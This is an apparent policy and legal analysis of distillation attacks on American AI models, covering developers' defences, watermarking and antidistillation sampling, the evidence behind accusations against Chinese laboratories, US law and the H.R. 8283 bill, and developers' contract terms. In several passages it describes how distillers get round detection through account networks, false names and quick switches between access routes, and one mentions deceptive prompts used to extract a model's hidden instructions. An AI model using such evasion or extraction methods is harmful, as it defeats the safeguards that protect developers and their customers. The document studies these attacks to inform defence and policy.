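In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested its newer defences had together cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that this is measured in reasoning tokens extracted. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of preserved thinking from that of the classifiers and bans. It also can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice, so measured extraction would fall if distillers got better at hiding.

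Even a reduction of this size might not be enough. If it applied evenly to a campaign as large as Alibaba's, between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges would still expose the model's reasoning. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to train its R1 student models.

Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic observed Zhipu giving up on Fable's hacking skills and turning to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because Zhipu's staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Each developer's defences therefore protect its own models but may push distillers towards its competitors. An old model can also undermine the protection of a new one for as long as it remains on sale.

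### Watermarks and spoiled samples

Researchers have proposed two other defences that leave the text visible but change how the model chooses its words.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 50 per cent green tokens, or about 500 in a passage of 1,000. A passage with 560 is 3.8 standard deviations above that (one standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8 tokens). An excess at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 13,000 unmarked passages.

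A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's bias. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected this with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked. However, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that a student's developer could remove the inherited bias while keeping most of the benefit of the training.

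A watermark provides evidence of copying after the fact but doesn't prevent it. That evidence can be misleading, because a laboratory that trains on web pages may absorb watermarked text that other people have posted. Watermarking also usually distorts word choice slightly for honest customers, which matters most where there are few acceptable ways to write something, as in computer code.

The other approach tries to make the text bad for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues adjust the teacher's choice of each token:

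probability of a token ∝ exp(log p / τ + λ × Δ)

Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability for a token, τ is a temperature, and Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student. λ controls how strongly that harm affects the choice of token. The teacher's owner can't know which student a distiller will use, so it calculates Δ with a small stand-in model. On mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than students trained on normal reasoning from an equally accurate teacher. Li and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim with DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer instead of adjusting each choice as the teacher writes.

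Raising λ eventually makes the teacher less accurate too, and running the stand-in model requires extra computing for every token. The protection may also be weaker if the real student differs a lot from the stand-in. Customers who read the reasoning to check a decision get text that the developer has deliberately made less natural. If the developer already hides the reasoning, altering it adds little protection, and few customers would accept answers degraded in the same way. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards within its models to make outputs less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers, but didn't say whether these safeguards would alter sampling in this way.

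### How strong the attributions are

Almost all the public evidence about who distilled whose models comes from the companies that say their models were copied. They hold the logs, which they can't publish in full without exposing customers and revealing how they detect distillation. They also have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese competitors. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls, saying that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

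The evidence varies in quality. In its February account, Anthropic gave several independent reasons for blaming each laboratory. The MiniMax case is the most convincing because the company's behaviour fitted a product it had not yet released. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking the July operation to Moonshot. It told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons, which may be true but leaves outsiders unable to check the claim. The exact counts for each laboratory are also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

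US agencies have also accused Chinese firms of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory of 8 September, and the White House has separately accused Moonshot. Government agencies may have intelligence that developers lack, but developers also share their findings with the authorities, so the government's accusations may not be independent of the developers'.

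DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. Its researchers said that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages containing some text written by OpenAI's models, but said this was unintentional. This reply concerns a model from January 2025 and doesn't address Anthropic's later findings. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, and his article contains no response.

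### How much distillation contributes

Even if every attribution is correct, distillation may not explain the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic argues that their apparently rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think-tank CNAS, discusses the practice in the context of China's large and growing shortage of computing power. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

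If an average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would total roughly 750 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times as many. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 755 billion tokens, or about a twentieth of V3's training text.

Distillation could still have mattered despite the first figure, because a developer uses these examples differently from web pages. It trains on them late in the process, to teach a model that already has broad knowledge how to reason or use tools. DeepSeek's R1 students improved greatly with under a million examples, but they were small models learning from a much stronger one. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

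The student model also has to be capable before it can benefit from distillation, and building a capable model takes a lot of computing. Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of experimentation and some of the computing in late training, but much less of the computing for the base model. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to write software for its research, which could be valuable even if none of Claude's text entered a training set.

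The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the disputed exchanges, and compare the results. Only the accused laboratories have the data and the model to do that. Anthropic can run similar experiments with its own student models, as it did with the summaries. These show what distillation can achieve, but they can't establish its effect on Qwen or Kimi.

### Whether any law requires these defences

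No US law in force appears to require a developer to detect or prevent distillation. The November 2026 export rule covers computing power and sanctions law covers the customer's identity, but neither covers what customers do with a model's answers.

Two other laws come closer to addressing distillation. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but distillers don't access the weights. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and its preamble mentions model theft. A regulator could argue that large-scale distillation is a form of theft, but that would stretch the text, because the distiller uses the same service as every other customer and doesn't take a copy of the model.

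Developers therefore do this work voluntarily, and they lose sales as well as spend engineering time on it. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic acknowledges that companies in the industry often have an incentive not to block distillers, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A developer that needs the money more than Anthropic does could decide to keep serving them.

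## US law and bills against distillation: whom they bind

A developer that catches a distiller can close the distiller's accounts. To get compensation or a court order, it has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other kinds of copying. No US developer appears to have sued any of the Chinese laboratories it has accused.

### Suing a distiller

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The developer would have to show that the laboratory accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance can be hard to prove, because account sellers and front companies open many of the accounts. The developer would then have to show that these sellers and companies acted for the laboratory, or sue the laboratory for inducing them to break their contracts with the developer.

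Loss is even harder to prove, because distillers often pay for what they take. If an average exchange contained 5,000 tokens and cost $10 per million tokens, the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July 2026 would have cost about $1.15 million. Anthropic's real complaint is that a rival became better at taking its customers. A court would ask how many sales Anthropic lost because of the copying, and nobody has established how much distillation contributes to a rival's model.

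The distiller could also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts in which it owned no copyright. Model developers have the same problem. US copyright protects only works with a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it. A direct copyright claim over outputs would therefore probably fail, and a contract claim may look like an attempt to get the same protection another way. But courts differ on whether copyright law overrides such contracts. In 1996 another appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, even though copyright didn't protect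 the listings.

A copyright suit against a distiller would also be awkward for the developers. Authors and publishers have sued developers for training on their work, and a distiller could use the developers' own defence that training is fair use.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to anyone who intentionally gets information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorisation. A company can sue under it if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating. However, the Act probably doesn't cover a distiller who uses a valid account to collect training data, given the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Court overturned the hacking conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, so his improper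 purpose didn't make the search a hacking offence.

The developer has a better case if it has already shut the laboratory out. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures broke the hacking law when it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop, and got round a block on its internet addresses. The court added that breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have been enough. A laboratory that comes back under false names after a ban is doing much the same as Power Ventures did. The Supreme Court has left open whether a written ban is enough or a technical barrier is also needed, so a developer that plans to sue is safer using both.

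To win a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer would have to identify information that it takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because it is secret. It would then have to prove that the laboratory that distilled its model acquired this information by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. The laboratory would describe distillation as reverse engineering. A developer that sells answers to millions of people can't easily claim that each answer is a secret, but it has a stronger claim for the reasoning it hides from customers.

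A 2020 appeals court ruling about insurance quotes may help developers. Compulife, a US software company, let the public look up life insurance premiums one at a time from its database, and someone working for a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. The court held that this could be improper even though anyone could see each quote. Distillers likewise collect, in bulk, answers that the developer meant to give out one at a time. But Compulife's database existed before the bot copied it, whereas a model's abilities aren't stored as a list of answers, so a developer would have trouble saying exactly what the secret was.

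Trade secret law has an advantage against foreign defendants. In 2024, in Motorola's case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, an appeals court held that the 2016 act can apply to conduct abroad if a step that furthered the theft took place in the United States. Sending queries to a server in Virginia might qualify. A 2022 law provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant trade secret theft. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, urges Congress to declare that distillers have engaged in such theft, which would help make those sanctions available. The proposal suggests that current law is uncertain.

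Prosecutors may have an easier time with wire fraud. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that someone who uses a material lie to get another party to agree to a transaction can be guilty of fraud without intending to cause that party a financial loss. That description fits a laboratory that pays full price for accounts opened under false names. However, only the government can prosecute, and China doesn't extradite its citizens.

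The closest private case seems to be a 2025 suit by OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, against a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. Relying on both the hacking and trade secret laws, OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using a medical professional's credentials to get into its service and then using deceptive prompts to extract the model's hidden instructions. The dispute did not concern training on the model's answers.

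Practical problems may deter developers from suing as much as legal ones. The best evidence is on computers in China, and the accused laboratory's lawyers would demand to see the developer's logs and detection methods. Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. A judgment against Alibaba would be worth more than one against Moonshot because Alibaba has business and assets in the United States. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, concludes that the hacking and trade secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated, industrial-scale extraction.

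### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mostly by entities based in China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes four commitments. The administration will:

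- tell US AI companies who is attempting such campaigns and how
- help the companies coordinate with each other
- work with them on best practices for detecting and stopping distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The memorandum assigns tasks only to federal agencies. It offers developers help without imposing new duties on them, and it warns the distillers. The day after Kratsios signed it, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to raise the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

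IAPS criticises the memorandum for leaving out chips, which a distiller could buy or rent to train a model on the outputs it collects. BIS has since restricted rentals, but the November rule applies to large Chinese-owned customers whether or not they distil anything. IAPS also objects that the administration didn't name the legal powers it would use against distillers.

### The accusation against Moonshot

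On 22 July 2026 Kratsios went further and named a company, writing on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models, which could switch quickly between ways of accessing them to avoid detection.

Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew this. Moonshot had not answered Johnson's request for comment when the article appeared. On its website, the company described K3 as close to the best models but still behind Fable 5 and one OpenAI model.

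The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. The public had access to Fable for a few days in June, before it went offline because of the Commerce Department's letter, and for about three weeks in July before Kratsios made his accusation, by which time Moonshot had already released K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but they can't account for most of the work behind a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Older Claude models may have contributed more. Anthropic's September disclosure supports the broader claim that Moonshot was extracting data from Claude that summer, but Anthropic may also have been one of the government's sources.

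Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training models on Nvidia GB300 servers that it had either recently acquired or used through Thailand. This accusation may have clearer legal consequences than that of distillation, which no federal law specifically prohibited. Anyone who shipped those servers to Moonshot without a licence broke the EAR. If Moonshot only rented them in Thailand, the legal position in July was much less certain.

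### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress is considering a bill, H.R. 8283, that would create penalties for distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026 as the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, as cosponsor. A week later the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0, after moving the leading role from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

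In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a tougher policy on China, asked in a press release for H.R. 8283 to go into a package with several chip bills. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Huizenga proposed adding the revised text to the 2027 defence bill. It isn't clear whether the House adopted it before passing the defence bill on 22 July.

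On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version of the defence bill that negotiators had agreed on. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists three export control bills in it and doesn't mention H.R. 8283. Huizenga wanted H.R. 8283, his bill, to have its own division, Division E. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Division E deals with the State Department, and none of the nine divisions is named after his bill. Parts of it could still be inside a larger division. If they aren't, H.R. 8283 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it separately.

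#### What counts as an attack

H.R. 8283 defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's abilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The model's owner must be American. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

1. It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
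3. It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to develop or train another model.

Training on a model's outputs is not an attack if the owner permits it or the model is open-weight. Claude would still count as a closed model when Amazon hosts it, because Anthropic authorised the hosting.

The definition covers most of the campaigns Anthropic has described, but perhaps not all. Because the three conditions concern "querying", they may miss a company that only buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Moonshot's practice of forwarding customers' requests to Claude would count as an attack only if Moonshot also meant to use the answers to improve a model.

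#### How officials could infer the purpose

Officials rarely see what a customer does with a model's answers. H.R. 8283 would therefore let them infer the customer's purpose from all the circumstances, including the volume and timing of the queries, a focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence against MiniMax.

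An independent testing firm might fit several of these descriptions because its traffic can resemble a distiller's. The exclusion for authorised training wouldn't obviously help, since the firm says it isn't training anything. But officials can use the circumstances only to infer purpose, and would still have to show that the firm used false credentials, got round a restriction or broke the terms. A firm that works openly under its own name should usually be safe.

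H.R. 8283 doesn't set a standard of proof for any of this, or give a company the right to respond before Commerce names it.

#### Account sellers

The second target is the "fraudulent account network provider", a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally supplies accounts to get round a developer's location restrictions. Its customers must be "entities of concern", which include companies located or headquartered in China or Russia, companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, and companies that any of these control. The Commerce Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The term also covers any foreigner anywhere who conducts or attempts an extraction attack.

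A seller can meet this definition even if nobody distils anything. A company in Shenzhen that knowingly sells Claude accounts to accountants in Shanghai would qualify, although it would be an odd target for sanctions. Huizenga made an exception for services that help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression, so running a virtual private network doesn't by itself make a company a fraudulent provider.

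The first assessment might not cover an independent account seller in Singapore. It would cover only account sellers that are themselves entities of concern, and a Singapore-owned seller that takes no part in the extraction may not be one. The section on the Entity List is worded more broadly and would probably include it. IAPS recommends using "entities of concern" there too, which would make the two sections consistent but could leave that seller outside both.

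#### The public list

Within 180 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department, working with other export control agencies, would have to identify who had conducted extraction attacks and which entities of concern were selling accounts. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming those that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Sellers that only supplied accounts would not be on it.

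Being on the list would carry no legal penalty, but banks, investors and customers would probably notice. A company that Commerce listed by mistake could suffer serious harm, which is one of Maldonado's main objections. She expects the government to rely on AI companies' own disclosures and wants it to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing. Just Security is more optimistic. It expects a list with regular reports to Congress to make the government's reasoning easier to check than in ordinary sanctions decisions, which often rest on secret files.

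Both could be right, depending on what Commerce publishes. But Commerce couldn't disclose a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so a developer could help put a competitor on the list and then keep the evidence private.

#### The Entity List and blocking sanctions

H.R. 8283 would require the committee that maintains the Entity List to vote on whether to add distillers, the account sellers that help them, and companies at least half owned by either. The committee can already add companies without the act, so the main change is that it would have to vote, though it could vote no.

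The committee would have 210 days from the act becoming law, but it would have to vote only on entities that Commerce identifies through the routine monitoring after its first assessment. If Commerce took the full 180 days for that assessment, only 30 days of monitoring would remain before the committee's deadline. The campaigns of 2026 could therefore appear in the first assessment without the committee ever having to vote on them.

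Under IEEPA, the President could impose blocking sanctions on any distiller or account seller that Commerce identified as an entity of concern. The sanctions would freeze its US property and forbid Americans to deal with it, with exceptions for sales of food and medicine, humanitarian aid and US intelligence work, among other things. The President doesn't have to impose them, which Just Security sees as a strength because the President can offer not to impose them if the laboratories stop distilling.

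#### What developers would have to do

| Provision | Who acts | What it means for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Commerce, with other agencies | Targeted developers can choose whether to take part |
| Reporting channel | Commerce | Developers can choose whether to report attacks |
| Best-practice guide | Commerce | Nobody has to follow it |
| Public list | Commerce | Distillers risk their reputations |
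| Entity List vote | A committee led by BIS | Suppliers need licences to deal with listed companies |
| Blocking sanctions | The President | Americans must freeze property and stop dealing |

Both the introduced text and the later one penalize foreign extractors and account sellers. Neither requires US developers to detect distillation, report it or answer the government's questions. The measures in the last two rows would still create work for American companies, because a company can't stop dealing with someone it hasn't identified.

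The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) concludes that the version of the bill the committee approved would impose a private-sector mandate. The office expects American companies to do more monitoring, reporting and blocking, and to lose some business. It puts the mandate's total cost well below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major mandate, and estimates that the government would spend $35 million between 2026 and 2031.

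The office estimated a low private cost because it assumed that the act would affect few people or entities. That assumption seems reasonable if the government sanctions a small laboratory and some account sellers. The cost could be far higher if the President blocked the property of Alibaba, which has many American suppliers and business customers. The office published its estimate in May, before Anthropic's September disclosure about Alibaba.

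### Should breaking a company's terms be enough?

Suppose a software firm in Norway uses 5,000 of Claude's summaries to train a small model that sorts insurance claims. It opened the account in its own name and paid its bills. If the terms specifically forbid training another model on Claude's outputs, the firm has conducted a model extraction attack under H.R. 8283. It has also become an entity of concern, because the term covers any foreign party that does this. The Commerce Department could then list it alongside Moonshot. An identical firm in Ohio would face only a contract dispute, since the penalties apply to foreign parties.

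Maldonado argues that federal sanctions should not depend on a company's terms of service, because these are private contracts that vary between developers, change often and forbid much that poses little danger. For sanctions to apply, she would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. She also wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

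FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) replies in effect that the act already separates legitimate research from theft, because it doesn't cover distillation the owner approves. Supporters can add that the terms must specifically forbid this use of outputs, and that officials are unlikely to pursue the Norwegian firm.

Protecting authorised uses doesn't answer Maldonado's objection, which is about unauthorised uses that do little harm. The Norwegian firm would still be relying on officials' restraint, and a developer could bring more companies under the law by editing a web page. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court was similarly troubled that millions of ordinary people would be criminals if breaking a computer-use policy were a hacking offence.

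Maldonado's fix also has a drawback, because a laboratory could buy access under its own name, in a country where the developer accepts customers, and extract a great deal without account fraud. Congress could keep the wide definition for the assessment, which only gathers information, and require either fraud or very large scale before anyone goes on a public list or faces sanctions. That would protect the Norwegian firm and still cover a large campaign run through honest accounts.

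### Sharing information between rivals

Developers that share information about distillers also compete with each other, and US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Telling a rival that 200 accounts share one payment card is probably lawful, but a joint decision by three developers to refuse a particular customer could look like a boycott, especially if the customer also makes AI models.

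Just Security expects narrow exchanges of security information to survive antitrust scrutiny. But courts would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition case by case, and cautious company lawyers may not want their company to be the test case. Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that developers were still sharing only limited information about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed.

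In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar problem by announcing that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless renewed. It was never clear that the exemption covered distillation, since a distiller may use the service without breaking into anything. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the article's author, has asked the two agencies for a new statement on distillation and other AI security risks.

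H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel from developers to Commerce, but it has no antitrust exemption for developers that talk to each other. Commerce could perhaps pass warnings between them. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that the department would have to share information with model owners, but the bill's text only describes owners sending information to the department. IAPS proposes that the assessment also examine legal barriers to sharing, which would postpone an answer by at least six months.

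In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a more direct solution, an amendment to the defence bill that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks, including systematic querying (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It isn't clear whether the House adopted it. Any exemption would have to be narrow, because the largest developers could otherwise use security as a pretext to discuss prices or keep out smaller rivals.

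### Voluntary standards

The AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, write guidance on countering distillation and bring companies together to work on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

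NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so developers could ignore its guidance without penalty. A small developer might still find it useful, since it can't afford to study every new attack. The guidance could also become compulsory for developers that sell to federal agencies or large customers, if those buyers required it in their contracts. NIST's work would overlap with the best-practice guide that H.R. 8283 would require Commerce to publish.

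### Would an Entity List designation cut off access to models?

Supporters of H.R. 8283 often present the Entity List as the bill's main penalty short of full sanctions. A listing restricts exports of goods, software and technology, but it doesn't clearly restrict access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because BIS has generally not treated such access as an export.

In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department took the opposite view, and it could do so again for a listed laboratory. No court has ruled on the question, so a developer can't be sure which view a court would accept.

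A listing would still hurt Moonshot. It already needs a licence to receive advanced chips because its headquarters are in Beijing, but a listing would usually extend the requirement to ordinary computers and non-public software. A listing would also exclude Moonshot from the January 2026 arrangement for chip sales to China, which bars listed companies from even remote access to the chips. Moonshot could no longer rent H200s from a Chinese cloud company that had bought them under that arrangement.

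BIS added SenseTime to the Entity List in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, before the distillation campaigns that Anthropic accuses them of. Neither the listing nor Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers stopped Zhipu from using Claude in the summer of 2026. A listing is unlikely to deter a distiller that already uses false names.

Blocking sanctions would go further, because they prohibit Americans from providing services as well as goods. If the President blocked Moonshot, Anthropic could not lawfully sell it any model output without permission. Companies at least half owned by Moonshot would normally be blocked too. These sanctions could also affect American cloud companies and businesses that use Chinese open-weight models.

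Sanctions would also put the developer at risk. The Treasury can impose civil penalties for sanctions violations without proving that a company knew whom it was serving. If Moonshot were sanctioned and bought Claude's answers through an account in a false name, Anthropic could owe a penalty for supplying Moonshot, despite being the victim of the distillation campaign. The Treasury considers a company's compliance efforts and would probably be lenient if Anthropic had been deceived despite careful checks. A developer that skipped the checks to save money would have a much weaker defence.

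## Enterprise deployers, resellers and model platforms

An enterprise deployer has few duties of its own under US export controls. It must not knowingly help anyone break the EAR, and it must not deal with people under US sanctions if US law applies to it. Almost all its other duties concerning foreign users and distillation come from its contract with its supplier.

### What the developers' terms require

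| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini for developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs | No competing models, but in-house classifiers are allowed | No AI model without permission | No competing models |
| Location | Supported countries only | Supported countries only | Available regions only |
| Majority ownership from a restricted country | No rule in the May 2025 agreement | Excluded since September 2025 | No apparent rule |
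| The customer's own users | Customer answers for them | Customer answers for them | Customer must make them follow the terms |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing AI models. The company's *Usage Policy*, which is part of the same contract, forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, whether or not the model competes.

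OpenAI's business agreement, published in May 2025, forbids only models that compete with OpenAI's products. It exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A version approved by the US government's purchasing agency in April 2026 contains the same restriction, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its position.

Anthropic's ban on competing products is also hard to apply because Anthropic keeps adding products. A firm that sells contract-review software built on Claude might not compete with Anthropic when it signs up but might a year later.

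A customer that breaks these rules could owe little in damages. Anthropic's terms bar either side from claiming lost profits and cap most other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to fraud, which would help Anthropic against a laboratory that used false names. Otherwise, its main remedies are closing the account and seeking a court order. OpenAI, however, can claim lost profits from a customer that breaks its restrictions, and its 12-month cap doesn't protect a customer guilty of wilful misconduct.

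#### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes companies controlled through ownership from places where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China, including any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies were reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries. It argued that the authorities could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that some might distil its models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported an expected revenue loss in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

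Anthropic's ownership threshold is more than half, slightly higher than the one in BIS's suspended affiliates rule, which starts at exactly half. If a Chinese and a Norwegian company own a joint venture equally, Anthropic's rule doesn't automatically exclude it, though Anthropic could still decide that the Chinese company controls it.

It isn't clear how to measure indirect ownership either. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60 per cent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a German manufacturer. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company a 36 per cent interest in the manufacturer, but it controls the manufacturer through the holding company. Since Anthropic is worried about control, the manufacturer would probably lose access.

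OpenAI's May 2025 agreement restricts customers by location and by whether they appear on US government lists. It does not restrict them by ownership, and neither do OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement the company updated in November.

#### Lists and end users

OpenAI's contract is stricter than the law on companies on the Entity List. Such a company may be able to use an American model lawfully, but OpenAI forbids its customers to provide the service to anyone on the list. Anthropic's equivalent clause covers only access that the law prohibits, although Anthropic's ownership rule excludes most of the listed Chinese companies.

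OpenAI's customers also promise that none of their users are on a restricted list or in a country under a US embargo, with no exception for a customer that checked carefully and was deceived. Google's terms are less strict on this point because they prohibit developers from "knowingly" enabling their users to break the rules.

ConductAtlas' tracking page *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the January 2026 version as making the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use complies with sanctions and export law. This wording gives OpenAI a strong argument if it and the customer later disagree about who should have caught a forbidden user, though it can't release OpenAI from its own duties to the government.

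### Buying through a cloud platform or a reseller

Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already have a contract and monthly bill there, but they still have to follow Anthropic's rules. Anthropic (2024) already included its limits on training and location in its terms for purchases through Google's Vertex platform. The ownership rule also applies to cloud customers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic's restrictions can also apply to purchases through resellers that mainly take orders. For example, they are attached to orders through Carahsoft, a large supplier to US government agencies.

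What changes is who does the checking and who can see the traffic:

| Route to Claude | Who checks the customer | Who handles prompts and answers | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex | Mainly the cloud company | The cloud company, plus Anthropic for some models | Either company |
| Microsoft Foundry | Mainly Microsoft | Anthropic | Either company |
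| Inside another firm's software | That firm | The firm and its supplier | Any company in the chain |

The cloud company has the customer's billing details and often a relationship going back years, so it can find out who owns the customer more easily than Anthropic can. Its contract with Anthropic isn't public, so it is hard to tell how much checking it has promised to do.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Amazon and Google host its models on Bedrock and Vertex, and Anthropic normally has no access to customers' prompts or outputs. This arrangement suits a hospital that has vetted Amazon and doesn't want another company handling patient data, but it also makes distillation harder to detect. If a laboratory spread its queries over 300 Bedrock accounts, Amazon would have to notice the pattern, although Anthropic has more experience with these campaigns and more to lose from them.

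Anthropic may keep and review the prompts and answers for a category of "covered models", even when the customer buys them through Bedrock or Vertex. This overrides any earlier promise not to retain the data. A hospital that chose Bedrock for confidentiality must then accept the review or use a different model.

Anthropic's terms don't include Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that host Claude themselves. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic ran the models and Microsoft handled access and billing. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, so a Foundry customer that switches between the two developers may also change which company handles its data.

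Cloud customers have to follow the platform's policies as well as Anthropic's. If the service stops working, they may first have to find out which company suspended them.

### A European firm with a Chinese parent

Suppose a company in Guangdong owns a robot maker in Bavaria outright, and neither is on any US restricted list.

The headquarters test treats the robot maker as Chinese when it buys chips, but no US export rule clearly prevents it from buying a model's outputs.

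Only Anthropic's contract bars the robot maker from using Claude, even for its German payroll. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would let the company buy access for staff in Germany but not for those in Guangdong. A Bavarian engineer who logged in while visiting the Guangdong headquarters would break the terms.

If Anthropic asked the robot maker to verify its identity, deliberately lying about its parent company to get the service could amount to fraud. An omission in a sales form is normally only a breach of contract.

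A takeover creates a similar problem. If the Guangdong company bought the robot maker halfway through a software project built on Claude, Anthropic could suspend access once the sale closed. The buyer's lawyers should read the target's AI contracts before the deal, along with its leases and loans.

### A software company whose customers send prompts

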